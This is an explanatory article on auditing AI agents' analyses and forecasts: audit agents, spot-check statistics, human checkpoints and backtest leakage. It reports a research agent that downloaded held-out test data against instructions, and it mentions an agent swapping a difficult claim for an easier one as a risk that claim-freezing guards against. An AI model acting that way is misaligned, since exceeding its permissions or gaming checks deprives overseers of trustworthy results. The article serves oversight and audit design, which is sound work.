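An audit agent also found a serious error that nobody had planted. It traced some of the research agent's predictions to held-out test data that the research agent had downloaded against instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the last saved state before the download, tightened the restrictions and repeated the later work. Without the saved states, they might have had to start again.

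### The same auditor with a worse record

In a companion test without human reviewers, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three reports on classifying variable stars: one by their own agent, one by Kosmos, and one by an ordinary coding agent that they ran in a loop. They altered 25 claims from each report, for example by inflating an effect or deleting a caveat, and repeated this with five different selections. GPT-5.6 Sol then had to decide which claims were misrepresented.

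They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's run record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, since half of them were wrong. The auditor probably scored lower than that without the record because it flagged few claims, not because most of its flags were false. It could answer "uncertain", which didn't count as a detection. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's AI reviewer also needed the logs and code to do better than chance.

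Even with a record, the auditor still had to find the evidence in it. It did worse with the records from Kosmos, which were 50 separate bundles of notebooks and files, and from the coding agent, which left one large unstructured folder. Weaker auditor models lost more accuracy on these records than the best one did.

Audits missed some errors because the evidence was hard to find. One altered Kosmos claim gave the share of stars with a certain measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six audits caught it. The relevant summary pointed to another file instead of giving the true figure. In the coding agent's report, someone had removed a warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

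Anyone commissioning an analysis can ask in advance for a better record. Each experiment should have its own entry with the question, the code version, the main result, any warnings and the full results. This takes the agent little work and helps human readers as well.

The three reports contained different claims, so some altered claims may have been easier to detect than others. Language models rated the claims' difficulty without knowing which system each came from, and DiscoveryAgent's record kept its advantage among claims of similar difficulty. The result still comes from the developers' own test.

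The test also measures only whether a claim matches the record, as does the clinic report's 15.7% figure. Questions about the method can uncover other errors. In a genetics project, an audit agent helped reveal that the research agent had grouped genes as related copies because their names began with the same letters, such as CD, which compromised the conclusion of an entire round of work.

### Decisions that software can't make

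Eigner and colleagues propose leaving most of the checking to software and asking a person to step in at four points:

1. Before the checks begin, the person states the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any definition that the software must not choose for itself.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how they interpreted each claim.
3. After a separate audit, the person decides what to do about each mismatch between a claim and the code. They can order another attempt, accept the mismatch with a label, openly change the claim or record that the check failed.
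4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms a record of which decisions came from people and which from AI.

Between these points, the software must freeze the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an agent can't replace a difficult claim with an easier one. Each tool then gets its own code, written from the frozen list and never translated from another tool's code. Finally, an AI describes each piece of code in a literal sentence, which the person can compare with the original claim.

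That last rule could expose the clinic error. The claim is about the share of appointments that patients missed, while a literal description of the code would be something like "the share of rows marked as missed, in a table that joins appointments to phone numbers". A manager who can't program could still ask whether the two are the same.

The audit also changes one assumption or piece of data at a time and repeats the check to find items that should affect the result but don't. Here it would also be useful to look for items that affect the result but shouldn't. For example, deleting patients' second phone numbers would move the result from 15.7% to 18.0%, although those numbers shouldn't affect how many appointments patients missed.

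Some choices don't need a person's attention every time. The statistics version of the procedure has 14 default rules, such as using two-sided tests unless the plan specifies otherwise. If a plan doesn't name the type of test for a comparison, the software runs two common types and reports both. The person can then concentrate on ambiguous claims, disagreements between tools, inconclusive or refuted results, and serious mismatches.

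Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that this way of directing attention can miss errors. If every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will appear to have no problems, and only someone who knows what the author meant will notice the mistake. This is a real possibility in their own set-up, because one AI writes the code for all the tools, the literal descriptions and the audit. They suggest having a different model or a person repeat the audit on a sample.

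The procedure is still a design, with no measured detection rate. Its developers demonstrated the tool-running stage on two short mathematical claims but didn't run the audit on them. They haven't evaluated the statistics version or measured how much human time the procedure takes.

Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee that they have read the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that rewarding people for the amount they review would tempt them to approve work they hadn't read, and that "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review". A written decision is harder to fake than a signature. For example, the health service could require the reviewer to state how many appointments each group of clinics had and where that number came from.

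## How many items should be spot-checked, and which ones?

Few managers have time to check all 40 claims in the clinic report, so most would settle for a spot check, in which they fully check a sample of the claims. The value of a clean result depends on how many claims they check, which ones, and how carefully. The arithmetic is simplest if the reviewer picks claims at random and never gets a check wrong. Real reviewers don't work like that, but the results are a useful starting point.

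### The chance of missing every error

Three of the 40 claims are wrong. There are 658,008 ways to choose five claims from 40, and 435,897 of them include only correct claims. A reviewer who checks five at random therefore misses all three errors 66% of the time. For a report with n claims, f of them wrong, and a reviewer who checks b:

chance of missing every error = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

Here C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. If the reviewer checks ten items, the chance of missing all three errors is still 41%. They need to check 25 for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

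Rarer errors take even more checks to find. If only two of the 40 claims are wrong, the reviewer needs 31 checks, and if only one is wrong, the reviewer needs 38. At the 4% error rate that Nguyen and Bagci found, a report with 40 numbers has one or two errors on average, so the reviewer might as well check everything.

### What a clean sample is worth

Suppose the five checks find nothing wrong. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call the chance that the whole report is then sound the "predictive value of pass". Imagine 200 reports, of which 100 are sound and 100 have three wrong claims out of 40. If a reviewer checks five claims in each, all 100 sound reports pass, and so do about 66 of the faulty ones. Only 100 of the 166 passing reports are sound, or 60%. The general formula is:

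predictive value of pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m)

where p is the chance that the report was sound before anyone checked it, and m is the chance of missing every error in a faulty one. The table starts from even odds.

| Claims checked, of 40 | Chance of missing all three errors | Chance that a passing report is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 41% | 71% |
| 15 | 23% | 81% |
| 25 | 5% | 96% |
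| 38 | 0% | 100% |

The chance that a particular agent's paper is sound may be far from even. In *Into the Unknown*, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, compared with 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's 15. If each failing paper had three wrong claims out of 40, checking five claims and finding no errors would raise the chance that a paper is sound from 73% to 81% for GPT-6 Astra and from 27% to 35% for Claude Opus 5.5. Knowing which agent wrote the paper would be more informative than the five checks.

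The number of checks needed also depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak compare the loss from accepting a faulty report, L, with the gain from accepting a sound one, V. Accepting makes sense only if the predictive value of a pass is at least L ÷ (V + L). If the health service would lose four times as much from a bad decision about reminders as it would gain from a good one, the threshold is 80%, which takes 15 checks to reach.

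### Longer reports

If a reviewer checks b of a report's n claims, each error escapes the sample with a probability of roughly 1 − b/n, so all f errors escape with a probability of roughly (1 − b/n)^f. For a given number of errors, the chance of missing them all therefore depends on the share of claims checked, and the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the length of the report. If a flawed report contains two errors and reports are equally likely to be flawed or sound, reaching a predictive value of 80% takes 5 checks in a report with 10 claims and 40 in a report with 80.

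Bańka and Chudziak also simulated this with artificial reports built from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people have already fact-checked. With two false claims in each faulty report and five checks per report, lengthening the reports from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of faulty reports that passed from 22% to 88%. The predictive value of a pass fell from 82% to 53%. The simulation used the existing labels as a perfect checker, so it mostly confirms the arithmetic. But it shows why padding is a problem, since each easy, true claim an agent adds makes a faulty report more likely to pass. Asking for a shorter report is an easy way to make a spot check more informative.

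A longer report by the same agent will probably contain more errors, though, so catching at least one is easier. Suppose a report has 400 claims. If three are wrong, a reviewer needs 253 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 30 are wrong, the same share as in the clinic report, the reviewer needs 37. After catching one, the reviewer still has 29 to find.

### Clean audits of repeated work

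If the health service commissions a similar report every week, it can also learn from the agent's record. Suppose a share r of the agent's reports contain an error, and someone fully audits k of them. The chance that all k are clean is (1 − r)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3 ÷ k

Under the rule of three, if n audits find no errors, the error rate is probably below about 3/n. After sixty clean audits, the rate is probably below 5%. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI model wrote 140 short financial briefs without an error, which shows that its error rate is probably below about 2.1%, but not that it is zero.

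The same arithmetic gives the number of audits needed to catch at least one failure. This table is from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

| Share of items that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

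In their proposed audits, independent auditors would question staff at AI companies, as examiners do in a thesis defence, to find out whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand it. Staff would learn only shortly before the meeting that they had been selected, too late to catch up on work they hadn't understood. These audits don't check the work itself, but the numbers apply to any pass-or-fail audit of randomly chosen items, provided that the failures are independent.

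That condition often fails. For example, *VeRA* (2026) reports no errors in 209 variants of mathematics problems that its system generated, which bounds the error rate at 1.4% if each variant counts separately. But variants from the same family share a program that computes the answer, so one bug could affect them all. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0%. Lijo's 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and counting each set once would raise the bound from 2.1% to about 14%. The right bound is probably below 14% but certainly above 2.1%.

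A clean record also applies only to the agent and the kind of task that produced it. If the developer replaces the model, the old audits are much weaker evidence.

### How long to check one report

A reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking for errors in a single report. Lijo models this as a search. A draft contains an error with probability q, and if there is one, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it. Fixing it takes R minutes, while an error the reviewer misses takes up c minutes of someone's time later. A reviewer who checks for V minutes misses an existing error with probability e^(−V/κ).

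Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute of later work on average. The reviewer should therefore stop when the chance that the draft still contains a hidden error has fallen to this level:

stopping level = κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and an error that escapes the check wastes 10 hours. Checking should stop when the chance of an escaped error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ 0.85%), where κ is the 5-minute average and q is the share of the agent's drafts that contain errors. This is about 12 minutes for an agent with errors in 10% of its drafts and 18 minutes for one with errors in 30%.

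The reviewer stops checking at the same remaining risk for both agents, so in this model a better agent reduces the time spent on checking but not the number of errors that get through. That number falls only when the agent's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile. Showing that an agent's error rate is that low would take 352 audits with no errors found.

Trusting an agent too much shortens review but lets more errors through. Suppose 30% of its drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 3% do. The reviewer checks each draft for about 6 minutes instead of 18 and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but adds about 46 minutes of later work. Trusting the agent too little wastes much less time, only about 7 minutes per draft if the reviewer believes the error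 rate is 30% when it is 3%.

The exact figures depend on assumptions, including that each draft contains at most one error and that reviewers raise no false alarms. The direction of the effect depends less on them. Reviewers who expect a lower error rate have less reason to keep looking, however quickly they find errors.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested this prediction, but the reviewers were all instances of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each reviewer received a brief with nine figures about three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. The instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for a missed error, so checking everything saved time on average if the chance that the brief contained an error was above 4.5%.

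When the reviewers knew the true error rate, they checked more lines as it rose, but 96% of them checked either none or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three in four checked none, and at 10% or higher they all checked every line. Checking only some lines would have had some value, because reviewers limited to one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, and those limited to three caught 48%.

Lijo then gave the reviewers 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told them it was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews, the reviewers looked nothing up, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. None survived when the reviewers knew the true rate. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later, based on the time penalties in the instructions.

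Adding a warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewers could recognise errors, since they corrected the figure every time they looked up a line that showed it was wrong.

This small study tested one reviewer model with planted errors and explicit prices, and Lijo notes that it isn't direct evidence about people. It is still a good reason to keep reassuring statements about an agent's record out of an AI reviewer's instructions, unless someone has measured that record.

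### Checks that miss errors

The sampling formulas assume perfect checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If a perfect check would pass a faulty report with probability q, and the person carries out the check correctly with probability c, the report passes with probability at most 1 − c × (1 − q). For a check of one random claim in the clinic report, q is 37 ÷ 40, or 92.5%. If the person carries out 80% of checks correctly, the report passes with probability at most 94%.

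Suppose an analysis makes 40 claims, three of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 25 at random. A reviewer who recognized every error in the sample would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer only reads each claim and, like the *BMJ*'s reviewers, notices about three in ten errors, that chance falls to 46%, assuming the misses are independent. Even after reading all 40 claims, this reviewer would miss all three errors about a third of the time. Checking eight random claims perfectly against the raw data would give a 50% chance of catching at least one, so a few thorough checks can be more useful than many quick ones.

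More checks also produce more false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly fails one correct claim in 50 will raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time when checking 25 claims in a flawless report. The reviewer should confirm an apparent error before rejecting the report.

Sometimes the mistake is in the answer key. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on document work for financial firms, and one of the answer keys put a client in the wrong legal category. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. All the study's automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the problem only because the result looked implausible.

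### Errors with a common cause

All three errors in the clinic report come from one faulty join, and a careless reviewer would confirm them. The report says the clinics differ by 4.3 percentage points, and subtracting 15.7% from 20.0% does give 4.3. To catch the error, the reviewer has to trace the sampled claim back to the original table of appointments.

The next step is to find out what caused the error. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of the errors they find and their possible effect on other parts of the audit. A reviewer who only corrects the 15.7% would leave two wrong numbers in the report.

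Under the standard, auditors also project the errors in a sample onto the full set it came from. One wrong claim in a sample of five suggests about eight wrong claims in 40. That estimate is very rough, and too high for the clinic report, but it is better than assuming the reviewer happened to find the only error.

Sampling the claims in a report can't reveal what the report leaves out. To find unrecorded items, the PCAOB tells auditors to sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents when they suspect unrecorded sales. A reviewer can similarly pick appointments from the original table and follow them through the analysis. At the reminder clinics, 400 of the 1,000 appointments appear twice after the join. If the reviewer follows ten random appointments from those clinics, the chance that none of them appears twice is about 0.6%. Ten lookups would expose the join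 error more reliably than 25 perfectly checked claims. Such a small sample works because the error affects many rows, and ten appointments would probably miss a fault that affected only 1% of appointments.

### Which claims to check first

Some claims are too important to leave to random sampling. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify the risk of leaving it out of the sample. In the clinic report, that would apply to four claims: the two shares of missed appointments, the difference between those shares, and the forecast. Three of the four are wrong, and a random sample of four claims from the report would miss all three errors 72% of the time.

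The reviewer needs to prioritise the remaining claims. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by the chance that they are wrong, multiplied by the ease of fixing them and their impact, and divided by the effort of checking them. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking by the chance of error alone caught almost as many wrong answers as their method. But after simulated repairs, 72% of the wrong answers remained with their method, compared with 88% with the simpler ranking, because their method favoured errors that were easy to fix.

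Ranking answers partly by how easily they can be repaired is a poor way to choose which parts of an agent's analysis to check. In a breakdown by type of error, one such ranking left unreviewed all 60 answers that misrepresented the scope of the evidence, because those had no simple repair. A manager needs to know about such an error even if nobody can fix it quickly. A reviewer should therefore leave out ease of repair and rank items only by the chance of error, the impact and the effort of checking.

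 The chance of error, the impact and the cost of checking are enough to set the order.

It also helps to sort the remaining claims into groups (strata) and check some at random from each. Grouping by type of claim is sensible because it lets the reviewer check more of the interpretations, which were the least accurate statements in the Kosmos study. The reviewer then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the other 36 claims in a report are 30 numbers and 6 interpretations, and the reviewer checks four of each and finds one wrong interpretation. If a quarter of the 6 interpretations are wrong, that is 1.5 claims, so the weighted estimate of the error rate is 1.5 out of 36, or about 4%. Without weighting, one error in eight checks would give 12.5%.

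Some of the sample should stay random even when the reviewer has suspicions to follow up. Zhang and colleagues show that a reviewer can mix random checks with suspicion-driven ones and still put a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, provided that the probability of a random check is fixed in advance. In their method, the reviewer also lists everything that could be checked and only then questions the AI, so that its answers can't change the list.

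People who monitor clinical trials face a similar choice. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* describes an emerging consensus that comparing every data point with its source is inefficient, and that some errors matter more than others. A randomised study, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, supports tailoring site visits to each trial's risk, but it didn't test whether monitors could safely skip them. Monitors using a risk-based approach still feared missing systematic data errors, which is a good reason to add automatic checks of the whole dataset.

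For the clinic report, a reasonable plan would be:

1. List all 40 claims before asking the agent about any of them.
2. Recompute the four headline claims from the original appointments table.
3. Compare the row counts before and after each early data step, and follow ten random appointments through the analysis.
4. Sort the other 36 claims by type and check eight of them against the raw data, drawn at random within each group.
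5. Trace each error to its cause, correct everything that depends on it, and draw a new sample.

This protects the decision about reminders well, but not the rest of the report. If two of the other 36 claims were wrong, checking eight of those 36 at random would miss both errors 60% of the time.

### Choosing items by the agent's confidence

An agent can also state how confident it is in each claim, so that people can first check the claims it is least sure of. Ahuja measured how much work this saves, using six kinds of financial document task, four models and 5,093 scored outputs. The goal was to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. Ahuja chose the confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

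| Set-up | Share of output that people must check | Set-ups that met the 1% goal |
|---|---|---|
| No stated confidence | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, plus a second pass by the model to check itself | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Halving the work is a large saving, but the error goal was not met in 3 of 20 cases. Ahuja's summary describes the self-checking version as the only one that failed to hold the goal, although it failed in just one more case than the version without self-checking. The self-checking version also took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up.

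The saving may not carry over to an open-ended report. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. When the models summarised real filings, their confidence barely separated correct claims from incorrect ones (a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). AI reviewers' confidence scores were similarly unreliable in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's study.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) suggest a safer way to use a model's stated confidence. They group answers by confidence, check a random sample from every group and weight the results by group size. This works even if the model is overconfident, because the accuracy estimate relies on the checks and not on the stated probabilities.

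A simulation tested this with GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, of which 80.5% were correct. With 200 checks divided in proportion to group size, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points. Dividing the checks equally between groups raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many checks went to small groups. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so proportional grouping helped only a little, and equal division was worse than not grouping at all.

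Choi and colleagues also considered having an AI judge check everything, with people checking only enough answers to measure the judge's error rates. This needed fewer human checks than a plain random sample for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on the text questions, and for none on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken about four times as many human checks as a plain random sample. When most answers are right, a judge can score well without catching many errors, as can a tool that approves every number it finds in a log.

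If people check only the low-confidence half of the output, they learn nothing about errors in the other half. If they fix every error in the half they check, the output can meet Ahuja's 1% goal overall with errors in about 2% of the unchecked half. By the rule of three, showing that the unchecked half's error rate is below 2% takes about 150 random checks that find no errors.

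## How can a forecast be checked before its outcome is known?

One of the clinic report's headline claims is a forecast that reminders would prevent 2,143 missed appointments in every 50,000. A reviewer can recompute that number from the original appointments table, but nobody can compare it with the outcome until the appointments have taken place. Before then, a reader can examine the data and assumptions behind the forecast, test whether the agent's probabilities are consistent with each other, and check how well the agent has done on other forecasts.

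### Taking the clinic forecast apart

Correcting the faulty join lowers the forecast to 1,000, but it still depends on two unstated assumptions. One is that the effect lasts, although patients may start to ignore the texts after a few months. The other is that the new clinics are like the old ones. Reminders prevented a tenth of missed appointments at the old clinics. If they do the same at the new clinics, but patients there miss only 10% of appointments without reminders, the reduction is 1 point instead of 2.

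Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions, separately and together, to see how much the result changes. Suppose the reminders pay for themselves if they prevent at least 600 missed appointments in 50,000.

| Assumptions | Forecast with the faulty join | Forecast with correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| The effect lasts and the new clinics are alike | 2,143 | 1,000 |
| The effect fades steadily to nothing over the year | 1,071 | 500 |
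| Patients at the new clinics miss only 10% of appointments | 1,071 | 500 |
| The effect fades and patients miss only 10% | 536 | 250 |

With correct counts, changing either assumption alone would make the reminders not worth their cost, but with the faulty join, both would have to change. The error more than doubles the forecast and also makes it look robust, so a sensitivity analysis can't replace checking the data first.

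The report also gives no range. With 1,000 appointments in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −1.4 to 5.4 points. For 50,000 appointments, that is between about 700 more missed appointments and 2,700 fewer. An agent that calculated the range from its joined table would get about 580 to 3,700 fewer, which wrongly excludes zero effect. Even the correct range accounts only for chance variation, so the real uncertainty is wider.

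The forecast also assumes that the reminders caused the whole difference, although the two groups of clinics may have differed before the reminders began. Alexander (2026) gives a parallel from elections in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A party might be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after it wins doesn't show that its victory was the cause.

Tests with a known answer also work for forecasting code. If the reminder effect is set to zero, the code should forecast no prevented missed appointments, and doubling the number of appointments should double the forecast.

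Many forecasts have no formula to check, because the agent reads the news and states a probability, so a reviewer has to check the evidence. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, used a set of 287 yes-or-no questions they call FABench to test agents built on eight models, and read the research records of some failures. In one, several models relied on a launch date relayed on social media instead of a newer official statement. In another, the models applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin. A reviewer can catch both mistakes by checking who published each important piece of evidence, when they published it, and whether it concerns the event in the question.

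A wrong consensus is much harder to catch. Published box-office forecasts all overestimated one film's opening, and the agents followed them. Checking the sources wouldn't have revealed the error, because the agents reported them correctly.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

Before the outcome is known, a reader can check whether an agent's forecasts contradict each other. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one. If an agent gives a 40% chance that the health service will extend the reminders by June and a 30% chance that it will do so by December, at least one of those figures is wrong.

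An agent's conditional probabilities should also be consistent with its other forecasts. If the agent gives a 60% chance that the service extends the reminders, and a 70% chance that missed appointments fall if the service does so, the agent should give a 42% chance (60% × 70%) that both happen. It's best to ask for each probability in a separate session, because an agent that sees all the questions can make its answers consistent without forecasting any better.

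In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether contradictions predict inaccurate forecasts. They applied ten rules of this kind to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each set of related questions, they measured the profit a bettor could guarantee from the contradictory probabilities. They counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the rule about opposites on 58% of questions from forecasting websites. That rate is probably out of date, since these are 2024 models.

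The researchers then compared the contradictions with the forecasters' errors on questions with known answers. The table shows the correlation for two of the rules and for all ten together. A value of 1 would mean that forecasters' errors increased linearly with their inconsistency.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
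| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, but the simplest rule correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on the news questions. All ten rules together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam, which is unrelated to forecasting. Much of the correlation may reflect stronger models being better at everything.

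These figures also compare forecasters, so they don't show that a coherent forecast is likely to be right. The clinic report's numbers are coherent, and an agent that answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A contradiction is a good reason to send a forecast back, but coherence is weak evidence in its favour.

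### Brier scores, calibration and the length of a record

A track record requires forecasts that somebody can later mark right or wrong. "Reminders will help" is too vague to mark. The agent should state a probability, a deadline and the source that will settle the question. It should also define any term that could change the answer, such as "missed appointment".

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

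Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an agent gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight of them happen. The forecasts for those eight each score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the other two each score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25.

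Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. The agent in this example is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the events it called 80% likely happened. If only seven of the ten had happened, its Brier score would have been 0.22, compared with 0.21 for an agent that had said 70% each time. Overconfidence of 10 percentage points therefore raises the score by only 0.01, a difference that chance variation in a short record can easily hide.

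Detecting that overconfidence takes a surprisingly long record. Suppose the events an agent calls 80% likely really happen 70% of the time. A two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of noticing the difference after this many forecasts:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 137

Collecting that many forecasts at one a week would take more than two and a half years, and only forecasts at 80% count toward the total. The outcomes also have to be independent, which they wouldn't be if a flu epidemic raised missed appointments at every clinic.

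A short forecasting record proves little. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by the forecasting company Good Judgment, compares its superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate records, with prices on the betting market Polymarket. Across 16 elections, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. That one race could therefore change either score by more than the original gap between them.

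Calibration can also make a useful forecast look bad. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Giving five front-runners 10% each and the others about 0.5% is far more informative if one of the five wins, but it looks badly calibrated because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. The informative forecast does get the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

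Both of those scores are very low because the answer to nearly every question is "no". Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore aren't comparable, and an agent can get an impressive score by answering questions about events that almost never happen.

### Testing an agent on past questions

Waiting years for a forecasting record is seldom practical, so researchers often backtest. They choose a past date, ask the agent to forecast events that have happened since, and score the forecasts immediately. This works only if the agent doesn't already have the answers.

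When a language model forecasts events that have already happened, it may have learned the outcomes in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for their models, but it is approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi the following month. The model identified no meeting until they told it that its cutoff was November, and then it gave the correct date. This doesn't prove that it had learned about the meeting in training, because the press had already discussed a November visit and the date could have been a guess.

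Search engines can also leak answers, even when they are set to return only old pages. Websites update pages without changing the date, and old articles can appear next to new headlines. One page supposedly from January 2024 highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October of that year. Later events can also affect how results are ranked. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, an association that came from the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

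An agent tested on old questions can sometimes work out the answer from the question alone. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already has an answer, an agent that knows the date can infer that it must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had a problem of this kind.

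Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a model's score considerably. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given 60% to an event that happened, and partial memory raises its forecast to 80%. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, so moving halfway to the truth removes three-quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured this effect by training two copies of a model on texts that differed only in whether they included the outcomes of the test questions. A single document that gave the answer improved the Brier score by about 0.01, as much as correcting the overconfidence in the earlier example. Sixty-four documents improved it by about 0.06.

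Testers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is unreliable. Four of the five models they tested seemed to have leaks, even though all the questions had resolved after the models' cutoffs. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about events soon after its cutoff than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as a leak.

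They recommend looking for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the model's cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. They found one such change among current models, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Finding no change doesn't prove that a backtest is free of leaks, because their tests could miss leaks smaller than about 0.05, which is large on this scale.

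*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. It instead proposes splitting the reasoning behind a forecast into single claims, dating each one, and allowing only those that pass the date check. FABench similarly screens web pages, using an AI reviewer that isn't shown the question or the answer to withhold any page that contains later information or has an unclear date. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

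The screening seems to have worked fairly well. Wang and colleagues also gave the agents an archive of pages captured before the forecast date, so the archive can't contain later news. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the agents got from the archive and the web together, so most of that improvement can't have come from web pages that revealed later news.

The health service could run a cleaner backtest than most researchers can, because a language model is unlikely to have seen its private appointment records in training. The service could give the agent the records up to a past date and ask it to forecast missed appointments for the following year. Somebody would still have to keep the later files out of the agent's folder, as with test data in a machine-learning experiment.

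### AI forecasters and people in 2026

AI systems caught up, or nearly caught up, with the best human forecasters during 2026. The main evidence comes from live tests, in which nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on a scale where higher is better. In April, superforecasters led the best AI system 70.9 to 67.9, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

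The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment objects to this in *Not So Fast*. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an obvious interest in human forecasters looking good. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

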